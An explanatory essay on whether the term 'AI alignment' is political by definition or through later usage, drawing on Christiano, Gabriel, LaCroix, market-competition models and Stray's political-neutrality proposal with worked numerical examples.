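# Is "AI alignment" a political term by definition or through later usage?

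## What the question is, and the distinctions it needs

In artificial intelligence (AI), "alignment" is the task of getting a system to do or pursue what some person, group or standard requires. Researchers adopted the word in the mid-2010s while thinking about future machines more capable than people, and AI companies now also use it for the training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot. Some people take "this model is aligned" to mean that the model works as intended, while others take it to mean that somebody has given the model their politics.

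Both readings appeared on one web page in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Paul Christiano (2022) used "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to produce extremely cautious chatbots, and that people frustrated by them would come to equate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive". A commenter thought this had already happened, and that alignment seemed to have turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". The reply was that honesty and helpfulness still mattered more than political correctness in the work on ChatGPT, which does not deny that the work had a political element.

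The commenter was complaining about alignment training, a stage in making a chatbot. A developer first pretrains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including abuse and falsehood. Alignment training usually comes next. People write sample answers or pick the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred sort of answer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Positive AI* (2023) describes as the use of human preference data to align a language model's behaviour. In a related method, Constitutional AI, a model supplies much of the feedback by applying written principles. Developers can also use preferences during pretraining itself, and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* reports better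 results from doing so. In every version, somebody chooses the raters or writes the principles, and the procedure works equally well whether the preferred answer is the more accurate one or the one that suits a political party.

### A relation with two places

*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) begins with the grammar of "alignment", which expresses a binary relation. To say that x is aligned with y is to say that the two agree, so anyone who uses the word must specify both what is aligned and what it is aligned with. Without them, "aligned" says about as much as calling a plug "compatible" without knowing the socket. The target is whatever fills the y place, and the principal is the person or body whose wishes or interests supply it. "Principal" comes from economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent who may or may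 not carry it out faithfully.

In ordinary talk, people usually don't say what or whom a system is aligned to, and listeners fill that in for themselves. Another commenter on Christiano's page wanted ChatGPT to carry a notice saying it was aligned to OpenAI's own selection of raters, so that users could be angry with the company and not with the idea of steering a model. Researchers also leave the target unspecified. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports no universally accepted definition and notes that the "human" in "human intentions" can be anyone from one individual to all of humanity. The literature review in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) found that researchers often use intentions, preferences, instructions and values interchangeably.

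In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment and explains how all but the last can fall short. An agent that follows instructions literally can produce a result the person didn't want, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. One that follows the intention behind an instruction will also carry out a foolish or cruel intention, and one that infers preferences from behaviour will serve an addiction. The preferences a person would have if rational and well informed may still include harming someone, and theft might further a person's real interests. The sixth target is values, by which Gabriel means what the agent morally ought to do. Someone using the term "alignment" can identify the earlier targets largely by asking or watching the person the agent serves, but identifying the later ones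 requires a judgement that this person's wishes cannot settle.

Definitions of alignment also differ over x, the thing said to be aligned. Christiano's definition, usually called intent alignment, concerns what a system is trying to do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adopts it and points out that a system aligned in this sense may still fail because it lacks ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, present systems have, so much research in practice uses a behavioural definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A chatbot that "tries" to give the right dose of a medicine but gets it wrong is aligned on Christiano's definition and misaligned on the behavioural one. The x can also be larger than a model. For example,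 critics call recommender systems misaligned because of their effects on users, even when the systems maximise clicks as their designers intended. Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts of alignment in the research literature, partly by such differences in x.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a leaflet urging a "no" vote in a local referendum on rent control, but the company that runs the assistant forbids campaign material.

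If the assistant writes a good leaflet, it is aligned with the user's instruction. Supporters and opponents of rent control can confirm this equally easily by comparing the leaflet with the request. This kind of alignment does not depend on whether the leaflet should exist.

If the assistant declines, it is aligned with the company's policy. This can also be checked, though doing so takes more work than it seems to. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests models against organisations' own decision policies, meaning how much weight each organisation gives to each consideration. It examines whether a model's weighting moves towards the organisation's when the researchers spell out the organisation's background knowledge. In one domain, models that differed greatly on this measure reached similar accuracy in their final decisions. So "aligned with the policy" may mean that the model reaches the same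 decisions as the organisation, or that it reaches them by giving each consideration the same weight. A researcher can establish either one without asking whether the policy is any good.

Neither the leaflet nor the refusal shows whether a system is "aligned with human morality", since somebody first has to say whether it is wrong to write one-sided persuasion for a stranger. Gabriel defines the values target as what the agent morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". That qualification lets a speaker report that a system matches a community's moral beliefs while personally thinking those beliefs mistaken. Without it, the speaker is saying that the system does right. Gabriel notes that in practice developers can only align a system with beliefs about value, not with value itself, which makes the qualified reading more practicable. But most listeners probably don't take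 "aligned with human morality" that way.

### Correctness, morality and politics

All three completions are normative, because each names something the assistant is supposed to match. Being normative doesn't necessarily make alignment moral, and being moral wouldn't necessarily make it political, though people who call alignment "value-laden" often make both inferences.

A standard of correctness, such as the rules of spelling or a thermostat setting of 19 degrees, determines what counts as getting something right. Meeting such a standard is not in itself morally good. *Foundational Challenges* defines alignment by the developer's intent and accepts that alignment could therefore make a system more dangerous, if the developer intended that. Such a system would be correct by the developer's standard, even though nearly everyone else would consider it bad.

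A moral standard concerns what anyone ought to do or what is good, and many moral standards are undisputed. For example, no political party opposes the requirement that an assistant not help a user poison a neighbour. A standard is political when groups in a society contest it. A political standard need not be moral in any strong sense. If a company tells its model which of two names to print on a map for a disputed province, it defines the correct answer for the model and takes a political stand, but it may have no moral view about the province.

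People can dispute who chooses an AI's values as well as which values they choose. Gabriel asks who has the right to decide which principles go into AI, given that people hold reasonable and conflicting beliefs about value, and concludes that the main task is to find fair principles, not "true" ones. Someone could be certain of the true morality and still face the question of whether they may build it into a product for millions of people who reject it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for similarly extending the question from which values to choose to who has the authority to choose them and in which contexts.

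Some researchers hope to ease the difficulty with "pluralistic" alignment, which gives up the single target. A model might present a range of reasonable answers, reflect the spread of values in a population, or adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it. This makes any one choice matter less, but somebody still decides which answers are reasonable, which population to count and which perspectives to offer, so the question of who has the authority to decide remains open. Someone who says that a model "has somebody's politics" may be objecting to its answers or to the fact that a company in another country chose them, and evidence about the answers does not address the second objection.

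### Two senses of bias

"Bias" is similarly ambiguous because machine learning also uses it as a technical term. Statistical bias is systematic error relative to a true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where E is the average over many repetitions. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased in this sense. Political bias is a lean towards one side of a political dispute.

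A model can be statistically biased without being politically biased, and vice versa. Suppose that 70 per cent of a country's adults favour a law, and that a model asked for its view supports the law in 70 runs out of 100. As an estimate of national opinion, its answers have no statistical bias, but an opponent of the law may reasonably complain that they oppose his side more than twice as often as they support it. If the developer retrains the model to split evenly, he no longer has grounds for that complaint, but the model now underestimates support for the law by 20 points. A face-recognition system that fails more often on dark-skinned people because few of them appeared in its training data makes a systematic error. That error need not have anything to do with a party's programme, even if its consequences become a political issue.

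The senses overlap in practice, because lopsided data can produce a lopsided opinion. Jha and colleagues classify data that under-represent a demographic group and data that favour an ideology together as faults that enter through training, and their examples of complaints about chatbots include a press report on "woke biases". That grouping makes sense for tracing a fault to its source, but it omits the standard of comparison, which is the hard part of deciding whether a model is politically biased. There is no true value that both sides accept on whether rent control *should* pass, so anyone measuring a model's error must borrow one, such as the opinions of a given public. Measuring a political lean also requires a midpoint, and the middle of politics in one country may be well to the left or right of the middle in another.

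### How content attaches to a word

People who agree that talk of aligned models is now political could still disagree about how the politics is connected to the word. It could be part of the definition. "Widow" means a woman whose spouse has died, so "a widow who never married" is a contradiction. It could also be something speakers usually convey that the word itself does not mean. "I have read some of your book" suggests that I have not finished it, but I can add "in fact, all of it" without contradicting myself. Or it could be a connotation, as when "chemical" makes many people think of poison, though water is a chemical.

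"Aligned" could have some content by definition and other content that its use only suggests. When a company announces that its new model is aligned, it suggests that the model is safe and decent, since companies do not advertise agreement with bad targets. A critic can cancel that suggestion by adding "with its owner, unfortunately". Because the addition makes sense, it is some evidence that approval is not part of the definition, although philosophers disagree about how well such tests work for evaluative words. Whether someone says the political content is inherent or came later, the claim means something different for defined content than for suggested content.

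| How the content attaches | "Inherent" | "Added later" |
|---|---|---|
| By definition | To call an AI system aligned has always been to assert something about a contested matter | The AI term once lacked this content and has since changed its meaning |
| By what speakers usually convey | Speakers conveyed a political stand from the start, because they had contested targets in mind | Speakers began to convey it when companies applied the word to rules about what chatbots may say |
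| By association | The word made people think of politics as soon as researchers applied it to AI | Listeners came to connect it with politics through quarrels over particular products |

A person can consistently give different answers in different rows, for instance that a standard of correctness is part of the definition while the politics is only an association. The same feature can also belong in different columns at different times, because every definition began as somebody's usage. "Awful", for example, once meant awe-inspiring and now means very bad by definition. So what researchers meant in 2014 cannot by itself settle what the word means today, and today's disputes are poor evidence of what it meant then.

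There are three competing answers. On the neutral view, "alignment" names a relation or a technical task that leaves the target open, and the politics comes from particular targets and the public's experience of them. Christiano's post is an example. On the normative view, calling a system aligned requires judging it for someone and by some standard, so evaluation is part of the concept. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) calls alignment a "relational and evaluative judgment" and the problem of achieving it primarily socio-political. On the third view, which Jha and colleagues defend, "AI alignment" covers several concepts, and whether politics is built in depends on which one a speaker is using.

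## The view that alignment is neutral and its politics were added

The neutral view owes most to Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and at ARC, a research organisation. In April 2018 he defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His example was a human assistant who works as hard as he can for his employer. The assistant is aligned with his employer even if he misunderstands an instruction, misses a harmful side effect or lacks some skill, because the definition concerns only his motives.

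Christiano gives the example of an assistant who goes out to buy apples for H because he believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. In one sense the assistant is trying to do something H doesn't want, but Christiano still counts him as aligned, because his aim is "whatever H wants" and he is only wrong about what that is. The assistant also doesn't have to share H's tastes, just as an interpreter can try to translate a speech faithfully while disliking its content.

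The definition leaves open what H wants and whether H ought to want it. Christiano separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right, and his definition covers only the first. An aligned system can make moral errors, and correcting them isn't part of aligning it unless H wants them corrected. H could be a charity, a tobacco company or a ministry of propaganda. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise and that "what H wants" was even harder to pin down than "trying". He had no strong view that the problem his definition covers should be called "alignment", but he thought some term had to separate it from problems such as understanding what people want or "solving philosophy".

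Christiano isolated such a narrow problem because he was concerned about AI shaping humanity's future, and much less about chatbots. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he described a system whose goal is to make paperclips while humanity's is to flourish. The future would then be a compromise between the two goals, and if the system were much more competent than people, the result might be almost entirely paperclips, which no political party would welcome. He also didn't think avoiding that outcome would be enough. In a talk on the state of the field, he presented alignment as one part of a broader project of making AI go well.

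### The argument of December 2022

Christiano's post about ChatGPT applied the same idea to commercial products, with "designer" where he had earlier written "operator". He started from the premise that alignment was an unsolved technical problem. ChatGPT made up facts and often insisted on them when users challenged it. AI systems also produced offensive remarks and helped with illegal acts, "when the company that designed them would prefer otherwise". On this account, an offensive joke counts as misalignment because the company did not want it, so a company that wanted offensive jokes could have a perfectly aligned system that told them.

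If researchers then solved the problem, developers could decide whether their systems produce sexual material or comment on current political events, instead of leaving this partly to chance in training. Developers might choose differently, customers could use whichever system they liked, and legislators and regulators would set the limits. Christiano has opinions about these decisions, but he did not see it as his job as an alignment researcher to push for any of them. He concluded that people's feelings about alignment shouldn't depend too closely on their feelings about one company's choices. Someone who finds a chatbot far too cautious disagrees with its developer's choices, and would also need some way to steer a model to build a bolder one.

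Christiano did want to push for one decision, which was that developers should not deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He promised to help build public support for that rule and, if necessary, to help states intervene. This is a political programme, but his campaigning for it does not change the meaning of "alignment", just as a chemist who lobbies for a ban on a pesticide does not change the meaning of "toxic".

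The programme explains why he worried about the word's reputation. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10 to 20 per cent, and the backlash he feared from users of timid chatbots could damage the work meant to prevent it. One reader replied that the backlash had begun. Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on a dataset without sexual images, and annoyed users were starting to train their own models. The reader knew of one expensive machine bought for this purpose and had heard rumours of another, which is thin evidence of a movement. It is also unclear whether this was a backlash against alignment, since people who retrain a model until it does what they want are trying to align it with themselves.

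### Two developers with opposite politics

Two hypothetical companies, North and South, operate in a country where people are arguing about the minimum wage. North's owners want an assistant that argues for raising it whenever the subject comes up, while South's owners want one that argues for abolishing it. Both companies start from the same pretrained model and use the same training procedure, but each hires raters who reward its owners' opinion.

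If both succeed, North's assistant is trying to do what North wants and South's is trying to do what South wants. The assistants will contradict each other on wages, yet each is aligned with its developer. A citizen who favours a higher minimum wage can object to South's assistant and still agree with South's engineers that it is aligned with South. If "aligned" meant "holding sound political opinions", he would have to disagree with them.

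Suppose instead that the training goes wrong, and North's assistant argues for abolition whenever a user writes in Spanish. South's owners would like those answers. The assistant is misaligned with North, but it isn't aligned with South either, because it happens to agree with South without trying to do what South wants. The political direction of a model's answers can therefore vary independently of its alignment with a given party, as the neutral view predicts.

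The example leaves out the customers. A teacher who asks North's assistant for a balanced briefing before a school debate will get advocacy, and the product will be working as its maker intended. Whether she can find a better assistant depends on the market, and several of Christiano's readers doubted that she could.

### Who gains from control

One reader argued that there will be no backlash to worry about if most customers can find an AI that suits their preferences. A backlash becomes likely only if economies of scale leave a few large corporations making all the competitive systems, and those systems are all too cautious for many people. But in that case, the reader argued, AI would concentrate power in developers or governments to an unprecedented degree, and people would be right to object. The reader thought some of the objection could fairly be directed at alignment itself, when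 it means building systems that do what their designer wants, and asked why people shouldn't instead work on systems that directly try to satisfy the values of humanity as a whole. The reader added that, on some views, power concentrated in a few hands could be worse than extinction.

Christiano did not accept either half of the dilemma. He compared unhappy users to a man who finds most houses ugly, and who may end up in a house he likes but still resent the effort of finding it and the time he spends in other people's. On power, he thought the serious danger came from the falling value of human labour. Rulers have historically needed many people to get anything done. If machines can do the work, owners of capital may take all the profit, and a state may be able to oppress its population with little human help. These arguments do not depend on the number of AI developers.

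Christiano also doubted that the proposed alternative was technically possible. He thought a method that could make an AI pursue humanity's overall values could also make it pursue the values of only some people. The reader replied that a small group's values might not be well defined, if moral progress needs a large and varied population whose members have roughly equal power. Christiano's position looks stronger for the near future, because a company that can train a model on everyone's preferences can presumably leave some people out of the sample.

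The reader then objected that developers might compete on price and still fill their systems with the same ideology, which would give them the cultural influence of universities and the media in a far more concentrated form. Christiano expected this to be illegal if companies did it to suit their own preferences rather than their customers', and to make them an obvious political target. He didn't name a law, and newspaper owners in many democracies may lawfully promote their own opinions. He also conceded that a dominant political faction might impose its outlook on AI as part of a wider conflict, and that the losers would have reason to resent some uses of alignment. He advised them to oppose AI development itself, because hoping that nobody could control AI was a poor defence.

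Another reader made the complaint this way: developers do not share my values, so an AI aligned with them will not do what I want, but an unaligned one might. Christiano answered that people who don't share your values can still make products you like, and that you can choose among those products. Two theoretical papers can be used to work out when this answer holds.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a user, Alice, who has to make a decision and can consult several AI providers, each with its own interest in what she decides. Write u for how good an outcome is for Alice and U₁, …, U_k for how good it is for each of k providers. The main assumption is that, to a close approximation,

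u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c,

where c is a constant and none of the weights w is negative. No provider has to share Alice's goals. It is enough that some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to hers.

In one version of the model, each provider commits to a system, and Alice tries them all and then uses whichever helps her most. Suppose every provider offers her a mediocre system. A much better one would raise u, and because u is a weighted sum of the providers' interests, at least one provider would also gain. That provider has a reason to build the better system and win her business, so the mediocre situation cannot last. In equilibrium, when no provider can gain by changing only its own system, Alice does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider.

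A political example shows what the assumption requires. Let q be the quality of Alice's decision by her own lights, and p the benefit of that decision to some political party. If one provider cares about q + p and another about q − p, the opposite leans cancel, and an equal mixture of the two is q. If the providers instead care about q + p and q + ½p, every mixture with positive weights includes some p, and adding a hundred more companies that lean the same way would not remove it. Alice may still do well when the condition fails, but she loses the guarantee. Her protection therefore comes from variety among the providers' interests, and if they share an ideology, as the reader fears, a large number of companies does not provide it.

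Collina and colleagues also compared people's answers to public-opinion questions with language models' answers, and found that mixtures of the models' answers matched individual people better than any single model did. This makes the assumption more plausible for the opinions in the survey, but it doesn't show that companies' interests are as varied as their models' answers, or that customers can test every product before choosing.

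The problem is harder when there are many users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can tailor a system to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one. With tailoring, a version of the mixture condition ensures that every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system limited to the information all the providers share. Without tailoring, the same condition permits an equilibrium in which users get no useful information from the systems, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to prevent some users from acting on it in ways the provider dislikes. A stronger condition, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee. The paper also points out that better alignment techniques do nothing about a provider that has little reason to serve the user, which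 bears directly on Christiano's argument.

Other writers doubt that markets will help at all. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that an efficient market would help a few actors accumulate power and speed up the replacement of human workers before governments could react. Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suspects that the economics of advanced AI may favour concentration so strongly that no good solution exists. If they are right, Christiano's picture of customers choosing freely is much too optimistic. But both treat concentrated power as a danger that could remain even if AI does not take over, and the title *Alignment is not all you need* uses "alignment" neutrally, since it makes sense only if problems can remain after a system is aligned.

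### Casper's reply

Stephen Casper, a researcher who works mainly on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), soon published a reply that he said was not an objection. He agreed that bland chatbots could provoke a backlash, but rejected the broader suggestion that work on existential risk has nothing to do with present applications such as self-driving cars, recommender systems and discriminatory software. He argued that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, and that work on them would produce methods and laws that people could adapt for more dangerous systems. Improving recommender systems, for instance, requires better ways of telling what people truly want from what they seem to want. He added that the field needed allies, and thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that its neglect of present problems caused more hostility than timid chatbots did. His evidence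 for that last claim was mostly conversations with people who had felt dismissed.

Christiano agreed with most of this and said that some near-term uses of alignment could be top priorities for altruists. But he wanted readers to know what his own research was for. His group was working on ways to detect when an abnormal internal process produces a model's answer, and anyone who judged that work as a contribution to safer cars would find many of its technical choices bizarre. He also said that almost everything he cared about concerned "very simple aspects of our preferences". This supports the neutral view in practice, because people disagree far less about simple preferences, such as not wanting to die, than about the details of what a chatbot should say about abortion.

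The disagreement is mostly about research and only slightly about what the word means. A technique can be useful for both cars and superhuman machines even though the word "aligned" doesn't specify what they should be aligned with. Christiano's title made this confusion easy by calling alignment distinct from its near-term *applications*, and one reader proposed saying instead that it was distinct from how people use it in the near term.

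On another forum, a commenter gave Casper a political reason for drawing the boundary. The commenter said existential-risk researchers should keep a visible distance from people who work on AI bias, because the engineers building AI regard many of the people working on bias as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". Jessica Dai, who is sceptical of the talk of existential risk, also complains in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that public debate conflates speculative future danger with present harm. People with very different loyalties can want the two kept apart, so drawing the boundary doesn't show which side somebody is on.

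### Does "what its designer wants" favour the designer?

H was the operator in the 2018 definition and the designer in the 2022 one. The change makes no difference for a robot whose builder also runs it, but a chatbot's designer is a company and the person giving it instructions is usually a customer. The refusal to write the rent-control leaflet, for example, is aligned with the designer and misaligned with the customer. Someone who uses the 2022 definition and simply calls the system "aligned" has decided whose wishes count without saying so.

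The papers on competition show how much the choice of principal matters. They call a provider's model misaligned when it promotes the provider's interests over the user's, for example by recommending the drugs of the company that built it. By Christiano's 2022 definition, the same model is aligned if it does this because its maker wants it to. Both descriptions are correct once the speaker names the principal, but the company will be happier than its customers if the model is simply called "aligned".

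A defender of the neutral view can reply that a person can use someone's wishes as a standard without endorsing them. For example, a reader can point out a misprint in a propaganda leaflet, meaning a departure from the text its author intended, without agreeing with the leaflet. "Misaligned with its designer" can work in the same way. This reply is good for the full phrase but weaker for the bare word "aligned", because many people probably hear "aligned" as a recommendation of an AI, while few hear "free of misprints" as a recommendation of a leaflet's message.

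Christiano has not always kept to the narrow sense. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated notice about research funding, he used "AI alignment" for building systems that "robustly advance human interests". An assistant that faithfully helps its designer swindle pensioners meets the narrow 2018 definition but would be hard to describe as advancing human interests. To apply the broader phrase, a speaker has to decide which humans count and what is good for them, decisions the narrow definition was meant to avoid.

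The definition may also favour some researchers over others. In the discussion of the 2018 post, Wei Dai said that using the word in Christiano's sense felt like accepting his ranking of the problems, since it moved work on understanding and protecting human values outside "alignment". Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities, and regretted having defended his definition partly by arguing that it left out less urgent problems. He still wanted a separate name for the narrow problem, but he granted that the choice of name was "a bit loaded" because the word already carried weight.

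These complaints are about which H a speaker assumes and what gets attention. Neither gives "A is aligned with H" a political direction, but they do count against the claim that the word on its own is neutral in use, particularly for someone who holds that choosing a principal is a political act. Saying "aligned with its developer" avoids much of this problem and sounds less like praise.

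## The view that alignment is normative by definition

Someone who thinks choosing a principal is a political act can extend that view into a four-premise argument about alignment in general.

1. Nothing is simply aligned, so an AI system needs a target to be aligned with.
2. Whoever chooses the target ranks some people's aims above other people's.
3. Ranking people's aims is a value judgement.
4. Where groups in a society contest that judgement, it is political.

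If the premises hold, nobody can align a system without making a value judgement, and the judgement will often be political. Defenders of the neutral view accept the first premise, since Christiano's definition also needs an operator. They can dispute the conclusion by arguing that the other premises describe how people use the concept, not the concept itself.

The second premise has exceptions. When a hermit's household robot serves the hermit, it puts nobody else's aims below his. The robot still faces a normative question if he asks for a third bottle of whisky, because it could follow his instruction or protect his health, but no groups are contesting the answer. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion of alignment is about one person and one agent, and they urge researchers to think about "social value alignment" as well.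 A chatbot with millions of users is already a social case.

Critics can also challenge the third premise. A company may put its customers' wishes first because they pay, without judging that they deserve priority. A defender can answer that the company has still given some people priority, and that everyone else can ask whether it should have.

### Gabriel's two questions

Gabriel divides the challenge of alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. A minimalist approach to the normative part is to tie the system to some plausible scheme of human value and try to avoid unsafe outcomes, while a maximalist approach is to look for the best scheme for a whole society or the world.

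The neutral view would be considerably stronger if engineers could solve the technical problem first, in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. Gabriel calls the idea that this is possible the "simple thesis." Christiano's picture, in which developers first gain control of their systems and then decide how to use that control, is close to this.

Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because of how reinforcement learning works. The agent learns by trial and error to collect the most numerical reward over time. Act utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever produces the most happiness, has the same structure, so it should be comparatively easy to encode. Rights are harder to encode. Suppose a hospital robot earns 1 point for each patient it makes comfortable and loses 100 points for sedating someone without consent. It will sedate an unwilling patient whenever doing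 so makes more than 100 others comfortable. A right is supposed to rule that out however many people would benefit. Engineers can impose a constraint instead of a penalty, but Gabriel notes that the most promising methods require them to specify the constraint fully in advance, and that the agent tends to respect it only approximately.

He also considers methods that don't require writing down principles, such as having an agent imitate a moral expert or infer values from large amounts of human behaviour. The normative question then "simply returns in different guises". Somebody has to pick the expert, or decide whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths. The data can't settle this, because people don't always do what they ought to.

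The two parts are also connected in practice. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which takes up Gabriel's doubt, concludes that the choice of target can affect which technical approach is feasible, because targets differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data. For example, a company can read its users' instructions in its own logs, but it would have to follow those users for years to learn whether the product improved their lives. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, accepts that separating the two parts helps to narrow a paper's scope but warns that doing so obscures how they interact.

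These are good reasons not to treat alignment techniques as neutral tools, but they give weaker support to a claim about the definition. A typewriter with only Latin letters favours English over Arabic, and its maker ought to think about that, but "typed" doesn't mean "written in Latin letters". If reinforcement learning suits utilitarians better than people who believe in rights, the second group will find it harder to build the system they want, but "aligned with a bill of rights" will still mean the same thing. Gabriel himself thinks the simple thesis may express a worthwhile design aim, namely technology compatible with a wide range of values, which developers would have to work towards deliberately. Nobody could pursue that aim if alignment contained one particular set of values by definition.

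### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix thinks the division into technical and normative parts leaves out much of the politics. He starts from the economic theory of principals and agents and asks when delegating a task to an AI system goes wrong. It can go wrong because the system's objective function, the quantity it learns to maximise, differs from what the principal wants, or because the principal and the system have different information. Since there are usually many possible principals, LaCroix describes misalignment along the three axes of objectives, information and principals.

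Predictive policing, in which software advises a police force where to patrol, can go wrong on all three. The stated objective is less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers use arrest records as a substitute. Arrest records measure police activity better than they measure crime. A heavily patrolled district produces many arrests, so the software recommends more patrols there, which produce more arrests.

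The information axis covers what the principal cannot find out, such as how the system reaches its results, whether the results are good, or what the system could do before the principal relied on it. A police chief may not be able to tell whether a recommendation reflects crime or old patrol routes, and residents of the district usually know even less.

On the principals axis, LaCroix distinguishes shareholders (including developers, companies, regulators and users) from stakeholders, the people a system affects. If the police force got exactly the patrol plan it wanted but the residents wanted something else, the plan would be aligned relative to the force and misaligned relative to the residents.

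Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another and can even set it back. For instance, if the city consults more residents, it may find it harder to write a single objective. LaCroix objects that choosing values and encoding them both belong mainly to the objectives axis. A city could choose good values and encode them perfectly, and the public might still have no way to inspect the system and no say in its use. He therefore concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering. Regulators and liability rules can constrain the objectives, audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can widen the set of people whose interests count. A fair procedure for choosing values would help widen that set but wouldn't fix a bad objective function or make the system easier to inspect.

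LaCroix doesn't think a score could replace these institutions. He argues that for sufficiently complex aims nobody can measure misalignment even in principle, because anyone who could measure the gap between the objective function and the true objective could use that measure to write a better objective function. This seems too strong, because a panel of experienced judges might assess fifty sentencing recommendations quite well and still be far too slow to guide training on millions.

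LaCroix's definition is also closer to Christiano's than his conclusion suggests. It refers to the true objective of "the principal(s)" without saying who they are, much as Christiano's refers to H without saying who H is. LaCroix counts the struggle over who the principals should be as part of the alignment problem, while Christiano treats it as a separate problem. Their disagreement is partly about how much the name of a research field should cover, and the residents need a say in the patrol plan whichever of them is right.

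### Values that researchers leave unnamed

Even if values are part of the concept, researchers often don't say which values they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Ninety-one per cent named no specific group whose values the system should follow, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values.

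The percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues found the papers by collecting work that cited four well-known ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the search would naturally turn up a lot of work on preferences. Two readers judged each paper, and they agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. After a correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect.

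A separate survey, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), found something similar, though. Its annotators labeled the target of each of 281 language technology papers, most often as "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so some of the researchers may have named a target in the full text.

Two of the papers that Smart and colleagues quote show why both sides can claim this evidence. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues described their approach to alignment as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided someone could supply enough feedback. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues, who had trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledged that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". The neutral view is right that the method can take feedback from anyone. But the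 finished model had to learn from somebody, so the normative view is right that it has a target, even if the researchers don't name one.

Some researchers include values in the definition. Dönmez and Falenska define sociotechnical alignment in terms of the social desirability of AI behaviour and call it "inherently normative". *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes value alignment as the effort to align AI with human ethical and societal standards. Both phrases are normative by definition, but the words "sociotechnical" and "value" may be what makes them so, and the definitions therefore don't show that "alignment" is normative on its own.

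### Maximum equal approval as a test case

If choosing a principal always favours somebody, a developer might look for a rule that favours every side equally. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes one that is precise enough to test in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He suggests that on a controversial topic a system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. He calls this "maximum equal approval". People can approve of an answer they wouldn't have written themselves, as long as they think it represents their view fairly among others.

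*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other available answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The rule is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose a user asks whether a city should adopt rent control, and a developer tests five possible answers on supporters and opponents.

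| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for rent control only | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| The case against it only | 25% | 80% | 55 points |
| Both cases at equal length | 68% | 66% | 2 points |
| Both cases, with tenants' stories added | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| A refusal to discuss the subject | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer the answer that gives the two cases equal length. The other four answers are on the frontier, since moving from any one to another loses approval on one side. The rule picks the equal-length answer, which has the smallest gap of the four.

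Now suppose that 70 per cent of the city's residents support rent control. Overall approval of the equal-length answer is 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 66, or 67.4 per cent. Adding the tenants' stories raises it to 73.2 per cent, and even the one-sided case for rent control gets 68.5 per cent. A developer who wanted to satisfy as many residents as possible would therefore reject the answer chosen for maximum equal approval. Stray and colleagues also mention the option of making approval proportional to the number of people on each side. In this city, supporters should then approve at about 2.3 times the rate of opponents. The one-sided case for rent control comes closest, at 2.8 times, so a developer using this version of balance would choose an answer that 70 per cent of opponents dislike.

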